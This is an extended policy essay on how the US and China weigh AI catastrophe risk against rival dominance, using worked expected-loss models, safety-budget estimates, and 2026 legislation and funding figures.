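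The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed a timetable. Each company must set up its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

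Such audits should reduce a company's lead about as little as the state safety laws do. How much they reduce risk depends on what happens when an auditor finds a problem. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a training run or a release, and a company that is level with its competitors will be tempted to dispute the auditor's findings.

The order that renamed AI came on the same day. It doesn't change any legal definition, but it gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a definition of "super intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. Until Congress adopts a narrower meaning, the term makes it harder to write a rule that covers only the dangerous systems.

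### Two losses without numbers

| Document | What a rival's lead would cost | What AI failure would cost | What it gave to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI report, 2021 | Military strength, liberal values | Unreliable weapons, accidental escalation | Proposals for testing and nuclear safeguards |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | National security, democratic norms | Hacking, weapons, AI acting maliciously | Voluntary testing by a small institute |
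| Order of January 2025 | Not described | Not described | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Standards, markets, military benefits | Unpredictable systems, hacking, weapons | Research and tests, without a budget |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Standards, military advantage | Not described | Nothing |
| Directives of June 2026 | Military superiority | Hacking, military AI that nobody can correct | Voluntary access to models, research if funds allow |
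| White House accord, 2026 | Not described | Misaligned models, hacking, weapons | Company controls and audits, without penalties |

The lack of numbers isn't surprising, because presidents write strategies to set goals, and the rules for cost-benefit analysis bind the agencies that carry them out. OMB estimates what executive orders will cost the budget, but those estimates leave out deaths and lost freedom. Officials have also taken the goal of leading in AI as given, much as Circular A-94 recommends for defence.

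Officials could produce rough estimates at little expense. The NSA already has to set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and the intelligence agencies routinely attach probabilities to their judgements. Their analysts could also estimate how much a month's delay would lower the American chance of winning, or how likely China would be to coerce the United States if China won. Even wide ranges would show whether officials disagree about the danger of AI, the danger of China or the drawbacks of testing.

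### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress and their advisers have gone further than presidents, both towards competition and towards safety. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor the relationship, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI its first recommendation. It called for long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The recommendation included no budget or safety conditions.

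The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Such a system carries the full risk of catastrophe, so the commission was proposing to raise the US chance of winning without trying to reduce the risk from its own AI. An openly declared national race would also give China a reason to start one, which could erase that gain. A government project could in principle be more secure and cautious than competing companies, but the commission didn't make that argument.

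In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies are coming to depend on these models and that removing them later would take years. Their concern covers both competition with China and safety, since a dependent country is easier to pressure and open models are easy to misuse. They would ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

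They would also build up American open models, which would win back customers and reduce the dependence on China. This would not reduce misuse, because a terrorist can strip the safeguards from an American open model as easily as from a Chinese one, and a more capable model would be more useful to him.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the AI race. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine objected that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency".

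For a government that counts only its own citizens, the bill's value depends mainly on China's response. In the worked example, Americans' expected loss is 0.161 if both countries race and 0.405 if only China does. Leaving aside the benefits of AI that Americans would forgo, a ban lowers their expected loss only if China is at least 60 percent likely to stop as well. If the risk of catastrophe were 40 percent in both countries, a 25 percent chance of China stopping would be enough. Sanders has appeared with Chinese scientists at the Capitol to call for international cooperation. His bill makes much more sense as part of an agreement with China than on its own.

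### Whether industry sold Washington the race

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it served their interests. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

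Some companies wanted government money as well as lighter rules. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States three to one on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In 2025, OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that would help China achieve "global AI superiority".

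This is good evidence that companies used the argument when it suited them, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. Industry was not alone in making it. Transformer also names RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, as influences on Biden's export controls. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, which worries about AI catastrophes and is also Transformer's main funder. People who feared losing control of AI helped spread the idea of a race because they wanted China to have fewer chips.

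The competition is real, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, who thinks China may be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope. Presidents of both parties, with access to secret intelligence, reached similar conclusions. It is much less clear that the two countries are racing for the same thing. Transformer argues that Chinese leaders care more about using AI across the economy than about reaching AGI first. If so, American officials may be overestimating how close China is to a decisive advantage and underestimating its progress in factories and drones.

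A company's position on chip export controls is one test of whether it believes its own warnings about China, because the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead but can cost the company money. Nvidia calls them "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter ones. Sacks makes a serious argument for their side, that China will build its own chips sooner if it can't buy American ones. But by Alexander's estimates, unrestricted chip sales would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months, while the safety laws would shorten it by three to six days. A company that opposes safety testing because of China, but also wants to sell China advanced chips, has to explain why it objects to the much smaller loss.

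## How China's government weighs the same two losses

In the one-shot race models, both states fear a catastrophe about equally. If one state is less worried, it races and the other has to follow. Chinese officials have published no estimate of the chance of catastrophe or of the harm from American dominance, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from what the officials order, fund and warn against.

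### Plans for spreading AI through the economy

China's most important recent AI policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched in August 2025 with *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The State Council told ministries and provinces to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and foreign cooperation. It set a target penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, but set no target for AGI. Security comes last among the policy's eight supporting measures, and the dangers listed there are everyday ones, such as opaque models, false answers and algorithmic bias.

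China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI only briefly. A post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the passage as a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't yet convinced that making current models bigger is the only way to get there. The Chinese term is also ambiguous and, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out, doesn't necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI".

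Xi Jinping has told provincial governments not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" when they develop new industries, according to Tom's Hardware. He was worried about wasteful spending, so the warning is not evidence that he fears runaway AI.

### What officials mean by control

Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger since 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that countries must weigh AI development against security risks and urgently need a global consensus (The Star's *Human control in AI race*, 2025). The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the same time, proposed common risk testing, sharing of threat information and a central role for the United Nations.

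The most detailed official account of the dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by the standards committee TC260 under the direction of China's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the second version, from September 2025, added terrorists' use of AI to build weapons, discussed the loss of human control at greater length, and recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer still thought China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice.

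A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI had begun to improve itself recursively, and said people should watch whether its speed and direction would escape human prediction and control. A few lines later, it gave development and safety equal weight, then called promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

Companies don't have to follow the framework. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, the law scholar Wen Yuheng called it guidance that regulators can measure companies against (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026, "AI safety governance, upgraded again"). Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But an official at the internet regulator told CCTV that China still urgently needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source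 components and weak safeguards (央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026, "What Framework 3.0 focuses on").

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi himself called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", an apparent reference to American chip controls. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She doubts that he means the same thing by this as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

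The security minister, Chen Yixin, stated his priorities more clearly in an essay published in September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) summarises the essay, which lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen fears that hostile forces will use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not slower development. Lee concludes that Chinese officials mostly debate speed against control, rather than speed against safety as Americans do.

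The Party therefore worries about losing control over Chinese society, a loss the formula leaves out. Lee thinks a Chinese developer has more to fear from breaking rules on political content than from crossing some future danger threshold. This diverts caution to a problem that has little to do with catastrophe, although a government used to supervising its companies this closely could also stop a dangerous project quickly if it recognised one.

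The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026, in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that such AI could endanger humanity's existence. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, no Chinese outlet of such authority has used stronger words about existential risk. The article doesn't propose slowing down, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's own view.

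The armed forces seem even less inclined to slow down. A defence ministry spokesman did say in March that people must keep control of weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). But he was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, which gave him an easy chance to criticise the United States. Lee finds little evidence in China's published military doctrine that anyone there is pressing for restraint.

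### State-media reactions to the American slowdown debate

Chinese state media treated the American argument in September 2026 over slowing AI development as a dispute between two groups with the same aim. Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think that the company leaders who want to slow down and the politicians who refuse both want to contain China and preserve American primacy. One of them, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, predicts that "no company will actually slow down". In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the same newspaper two days earlier, Xin Qiang of Fudan University argues that governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. Both articles quote a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fear-mongering,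 confrontation and vicious competition".

These articles are in English and quote experts chosen by the Global Times, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its officials privately believe. But the complaint has some basis. Along with a slowdown, Amodei called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed.

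In the worked example, China has a 20 percent chance of arriving first, its own risk is 15 percent and the American risk is 10 percent. If American dominance is also three-tenths as bad as a catastrophe for Chinese citizens, the formula gives them an expected loss of 0.326, about twice the Americans' loss. The Party might rate American dominance as worse than that, since it could end the Party's rule.

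| American policy | American risk | American win probability | Chinese citizens' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 80% | 0.326 |
| Testing measure | 8% | 78% | 0.311 |
| Testing measure and tighter chip controls | 8% | 86% | 0.327 |

An American slowdown alone benefits China, because it makes American AI safer and China more likely to win. The chip controls in Amodei's package cancel that entire gain. A Chinese official who took the danger seriously could therefore still reject the package, so the foreign ministry's hostility doesn't show that Beijing thinks the danger is imaginary.

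### Whether China is racing to AGI

Most analysts of Chinese policy think Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used. Sheehan, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials intent on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, puts more emphasis on exports and thinks China hopes to dominate through cheap open models that other countries adopt. China is also courting those countries through diplomacy. In July, 29 states signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, DW reports.

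Chinese companies sound quite different. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who admits he is an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe.

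MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the Five-Year Plan's promise of "extraordinary measures", which covers quantum computing and other fields as well as AI. The promise therefore shows a wish to lead in technology generally, and isn't good evidence of a race to AGI.

These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about the government and the other is mostly about companies. The government's view matters more for the probability of winning, since only the state could pool the country's chips in a single project. None of the published plans orders such a project, though a secret one wouldn't appear in them.

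China's present emphasis on price and adoption may not last either. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it partly to constraints on the industry, the most obvious being the shortage of advanced chips. A country that can't win on computing power has good reason to compete on price and adoption, and it might change its strategy if it had enough chips. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, makes a similar point about research. Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, a view that suits a country with many factories and few chips.

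### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

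The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In July, when such controls were only a rumour, Arcesati wondered whether they would be motivated by concern about safety or about leaking know-how. The draft fits either motive. Guarding the technology implies that the government considers it valuable, which slightly favours the racing interpretation, but the exemptions also protect the open models that China uses to win foreign customers.

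If the licensing applies to new open models, it could reduce one danger to Americans, because Chinese officials would be able to stop a release that would help terrorists. They could also keep China's best model from American companies, which would find it harder to catch up if China took the lead. The draft doesn't limit what a Chinese company trains or uses at home, so it wouldn't reduce the risk of a loss of control there.

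### What this means for an American calculation

The table applies the two readings to the worked example. The win probabilities and rival risks in the first and last rows are illustrative, based on the assumption that a China in a hurry would be closer behind and less careful. The last column gives the longest delay for which testing American models is still worthwhile if it cuts America's own risk from 10 to 8 percent. These delays are calculated with the same bell curve as the earlier estimates.

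| China's aim | American win probability | Rival risk | Americans' expected loss | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly wide use | 90% | 10% | 0.127 | 11 weeks |
| Original example | 80% | 15% | 0.161 | 6 weeks |
| A race to advanced AI | 70% | 20% | 0.202 | 4 weeks |

An American government that thinks China is racing should accept less than half as much delay as one that thinks it isn't. Even that shorter delay, four weeks, is far longer than the three to six days that Alexander's figures imply for the state safety laws. If China mainly wants wide use of AI, the United States could reach advanced AI first and still lose markets and industrial strength because China uses ordinary AI better. Skipping safety tests on frontier models would do little to prevent that.

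Rival risk could be higher than either reading suggests. Chorzempa reports that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. That may be sensible for a company in second place, but a Chinese laboratory in the lead would have no American solution to copy for its most advanced system.

An agreement should be easier to reach if China mainly wants wide use, since a limit on training the largest models would barely hinder a programme to put AI into factories and hospitals. But Beijing may see no reason to accept even that limit. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, the Chinese attitude is that Americans are welcome to slow down their own AI if it frightens them, while China carries on. This is a reasonable opening position for a Chinese negotiator, since American developers create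 73 percent of the risk of losing control in the worked example.

If China is racing, it has more to give up, and Xin's objection about locked-in advantages becomes harder to answer. Equal slowdowns would keep China behind indefinitely. A common ceiling on capability would let it catch up, so Chinese leaders should prefer that. For Americans, a ceiling would be like a pause that gives up their whole lead, so they could accept it only if it removed nearly all the danger and their loss ratio was below about a third.

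Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The *Qiushi* article is some evidence that Chinese leaders share the fear that an agreement would depend on. A binding Chinese rule that made a company stop training a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence, because it would slow China's AI development.

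## How the justified safety budget changes with the assumptions

A country that invests in AI safety spends money and gives up some of its lead over rival states. Economists have estimated how much money a society should spend, but they usually assume it has no rival. Accounting for a rival barely changes the justified spending, but it greatly changes how much of its lead a country can give up.

### Jones's estimate

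Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a society as one typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The risk arrives at the end of a decade. His main result gives no weight to future generations, so his case, like Shulman and Thornley's, doesn't depend on them.

He starts with a 1 percent risk and assumes that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's income would remove half of what was left:

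Remaining risk = starting risk × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ), where n is the number of years' income spent

Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption, and assumes a starting risk of 1 percent. With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also value one future generation.

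Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best safety budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts the minimum at 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

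### A problem with the cost

Jones's main result seems too high for a risk of 1 percent. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones seems to have compared the benefit with one year of spending rather than all ten.

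The table counts all ten years and keeps Jones's other assumptions. The last column adds the chance that a rival wins the AI race. If the rival wins, safety work on American AI prevents nothing, so an 80 percent chance of an American win reduces the expected benefit of each dollar by a fifth.

| Starting risk | Best share of GDP, no rival | Best share of GDP, 80% chance of arriving first |
|---|---|---|
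| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 20.8% |

By this count, safety spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent without a rival and 3 percent with one. At the worked example's own risk of 10 percent, the best share to spend on safety is very large with or without a rival. The loss from foreign dominance doesn't affect that share, because safety spending doesn't make the rival more likely to win.

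The zero in the top row doesn't justify spending nothing at a risk of 1 percent, because it depends on Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces the risk, and he has no data for that. A researcher's first cheap experiments probably reduce the risk far more per dollar than the last of several trillion dollars would, and Jones's curve reflects only a little of that difference.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity might refuse to develop the AI at all if some risk of extinction remained. That option matters less to a government whose rival would develop the AI anyway.

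### Varying the worked example

For a measure that shortens a country's lead, the budget is the most win probability the country can give up before the measure stops being worthwhile. The table starts from the testing measure in the worked example and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. In every row, the measure cuts own risk by a fifth. The delays are calculated from the same bell curve as before, with American developers 7.5 months ahead on average.

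| Assumption | Break-even loss of win probability | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: loss ratio 0.3, own risk cut from 10% to 8%, rival risk 15% | 4.9 points | 6 weeks |
| Loss ratio 0 | 22.9 points | 6 months |
| Loss ratio 0.1 | 10.3 points | 3 months |
| Loss ratio 1 | 1.7 points | 2 weeks |
| Own risk cut from 20% to 16% | 13.1 points | 3.6 months |
| Rival risk 10% | 5.5 points | 7 weeks |
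| Rival risk 30% | 3.7 points | 5 weeks |
| Own risk cut from 1% to 0.8%, rival risk 1.5% | 0.5 points | 5 days |

At a loss ratio of zero, citizens don't mind foreign dominance, but they still have a reason to want their own country to win because, in the example, Chinese AI carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and American AI carries 8 percent after testing. If the two were equally safe, any loss of win probability would be acceptable. At a ratio of 1, a Chinese victory is as bad as a catastrophe, and the measure can take only about two weeks.

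Doubling the country's own risk more than doubles the break-even loss. The measure prevents twice as many catastrophes, and losing the race looks less bad because winning it has become more dangerous.

Rival risk matters less, and doubling it from 15 to 30 percent lowers the break-even loss by only about a quarter. A higher rival risk makes losing worse, but the additional catastrophes replace cases of Chinese dominance, which would have been bad anyway.

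In the last row, AI is ten times safer everywhere and the dominance loss is unchanged. Testing then prevents very little, so a delay of more than five days does more harm than good.

Over the plausible ranges, the danger of AI affects the break-even loss more than the danger of China does. Raising the loss ratio from 0.03 to 0.3 cuts the break-even loss to between a quarter and a third of its previous value. Raising both countries' risks from the last row's figures to 20 and 30 percent multiplies the break-even loss by 17. Two officials who agree about the danger of China may therefore still disagree about whether the United States should slow down, because they disagree about the danger of AI.

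### Research and testing that cost only money

A government that expects to win should spend nearly as much on this part of the budget as one with no rival, but a government with an even chance of winning should count only half the benefit.

Safety spending needs to reduce risk only a tiny amount to break even. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the country has an 80 percent chance of winning the AI race, and a catastrophe would kill 55 percent of Americans, then a billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from the country's own AI by one chance in two million. This ignores discounting, which would raise the required reduction somewhat.

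Safety research also uses chips, however, and taking them from other research can slow a company down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on making AI more capable, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. If extra safety research takes computing power only from serving customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date.

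In Gan's main case, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 percent. In a more dangerous scenario, it falls from 75 to 51 percent. More of the safety work should come early, because the knowledge gained reduces the danger at every later stage. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the size of the improvement is only suggestive.

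The lost service also hurts the US in the race. If China is trying to win by putting AI into its whole economy, an American company that turns customers away sets the US back somewhat in adoption. The company also earns less money to buy chips.

### Measures that slow development

Rivalry can rule these measures out. In the worked example, even a measure that removed all of the risk at home would justify giving up at most 19.8 percentage points of win probability, or about five months of delay. If the risks were 1 percent at home and 1.5 percent in China, the limit would be about three and a half weeks. At a loss ratio of 0.3, no delay beyond that could be worthwhile, however well developers used the time.

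A government should therefore treat its lead as a fixed amount of time that all such measures share. Five one-week measures use up five weeks of it, so a measure that is worthwhile alone may not be worthwhile after four others. Each measure should remove as much risk per week as possible.

Gan models the rival as a deadline, with no capability allowed to arrive more than 12 months late. Within that limit, a delay matters only through its effects on customers and on the risk. On the bell curve used here, by contrast, a 12-month delay would cut the American chance of winning from 80 to 31 percent, and even the first week of delay would reduce it.

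This affects one of Gan's conclusions. Gan finds that if a company puts more than 64 percent of its computing power into research, customers lose less when extra computing power for safety work comes from capability research than when it comes from customer use. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts suggest that it is above that level. But a government that also counts the lead lost by slowing research should more often take the computing power from customers.

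### Security and verification

Fear of a rival makes these measures more valuable. If better protection against theft raises the American win probability by one percentage point and does nothing for safety, it is worth six times as much at a loss ratio of 0.3 as at zero, and 18 times as much at a ratio of 1.

The value of verification also rises with the loss ratio, because secret cheating does more harm. In the earlier example of an agreement that halves both countries' risks, six months of undetected Chinese cheating raises Americans' expected loss by 0.038 if they don't mind Chinese dominance, by 0.093 at a ratio of 0.3, and by 0.22 at a ratio of 1. An official who distrusts China therefore has especially strong reason to pay for inspectors and for research on detecting hidden chips.

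Someone who accepts the rivalry argument should therefore want to spend more money on security and inspections and accept fewer months of delay. The argument makes it hard to justify a small safety budget overall.

### What the US government spends

The clearest figure for federal spending on AI safety is the budget of CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's share, according to *House Letter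 FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

These figures leave out companies' own safety work and what other agencies, such as the Pentagon and the NSA, spend on making AI reliable.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

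For each amount, the table shows how much one year's spending would have to lower own risk to pay for itself, using the same assumptions as the billion-dollar example.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Cut in own risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's current allocation | $10 million | 1 in 200 million |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 1 in 74 million |
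| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 1 in 21 million |
| 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 1 in 6,700 |

Anyone who thinks advanced AI is at all dangerous and testing is at all useful should find the first four rows easy to accept. The last row is less certain, because an office of about 30 people couldn't sensibly spend $310 billion. That is nearly a third of the $1.07 trillion defence budget (3.22 percent of GDP) proposed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

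The government spends much more on protecting its lead than on testing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That is about 41 times CAISI's allocation, though the bureau polices many technologies besides AI. The spending is easy to justify in the worked example, where it would pay for itself if it raised the probability of an American win by one in two million. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government also pledged $5 billion in July to promote AI in scientific research.

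Rivalry has even become an argument for testing. NIST's first reason for expanding CAISI is to speed up American AI and its "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Its second is security testing, which includes examining Chinese models.

None of the 2027 figures is final. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and negotiations were continuing in late November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

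### Whether the numbers mean anything

An obvious complaint is that all the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured own risk, and putting a guess into a formula can make it look like a finding. Obernolte made a similar complaint about his own bill when he admitted that nobody yet knows exactly how much money CAISI needs.

Break-even points avoid much of the difficulty. Congress doesn't need to know whether CAISI lowers the risk by one chance in a thousand or one in a million, since either would justify spending many times $100 million. Obernolte is uncertain about how much the office can usefully spend, which is an ordinary budgeting question.

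For other measures, the guesses lie on both sides of the break-even point. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay advanced AI by 3.5 to 5 months, because each late model also holds up its successors. At a loss ratio of 0.3, a delay that long is worthwhile only if it prevents more than half of the catastrophes that American developers would otherwise cause. Nobody knows whether it would, and researchers would need to find that out before the calculation could be used to judge the waiting period.

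Gan uses minimax regret, a way to choose without probabilities, to pick safety rules before anyone knows how well safety research works. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the testing measure lowers the win probability by two points and the loss ratio could be anything from 0 to 1. The largest possible regret is then 0.0146 for skipping the measure and 0.0024 for taking it, so taking it is the minimax-regret choice.

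But the result depends on the range of possibilities considered, and someone still has to decide which are too far-fetched to include. If own risk might be only 1 percent and rival risk 1.5 percent, taking the measure could be a mistake of 0.018, and the method favours skipping it.

### Inflating one of the losses

People can also make either loss so large that it outweighs every other consideration. Counting trillions of future lives can make the catastrophe loss almost infinite, and imagining an eternal world tyranny can do the same to the dominance loss. People can inflate the expected benefits in the same way. Growiec and Prettner find that the promise of AI-driven wealth can outweigh a risk of extinction only if human well-being can rise without limit.

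Expressing the two losses as a ratio helps because analysts who assign a large value to one are prompted to justify the value they give the other. If both losses are assumed to last forever, for example, much of the overstatement cancels out. Even a very high ratio does not change the case for safety measures that don't affect the country's lead.

By Alexander's figures, the state safety laws would shorten the American lead by three to six days. If they cut America's own risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, opposing them because of China would make sense only for someone who thinks Chinese dominance is at least three times as bad as a catastrophe. Most opponents probably don't think that, so they should argue directly for whatever other objections they have.

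A very large catastrophe loss doesn't justify every delay either. Even at a loss ratio of zero, where only catastrophe matters, the testing measure in the worked example is worth at most 22.9 points of win probability, because the rival's AI is more dangerous.

### Estimates from people with a stake

Many of the people who supply these estimates benefit from a particular answer. AI companies don't bear most of the harm their systems could do to others, and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful one, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Jones told Gilson that each laboratory can tell itself it may be safer than the others and so should stay in the race. Officials who have promised to beat China don't want to hear that going slower would be better. Safety researchers get more grants and jobs when the risk looks high.

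These motives are a good reason not to let one group supply all the inputs, though they don't show which estimates are wrong. Government testers could estimate own risk, and intelligence analysts could estimate the dominance loss. The testers would need to be free to report bad news. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead staff to soften their findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

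Break-even points also make it easier to check whether people believe the risk estimates they give. Suppose a company opposes a test that would cut own risk by a fifth because it would shorten the American lead by a week. At a loss ratio of 0.3, with rival risk 1.5 times own risk, that position makes sense only if own risk is below about 1.4 percent. If the company's leaders have publicly given a much higher figure, they should have to explain the difference.
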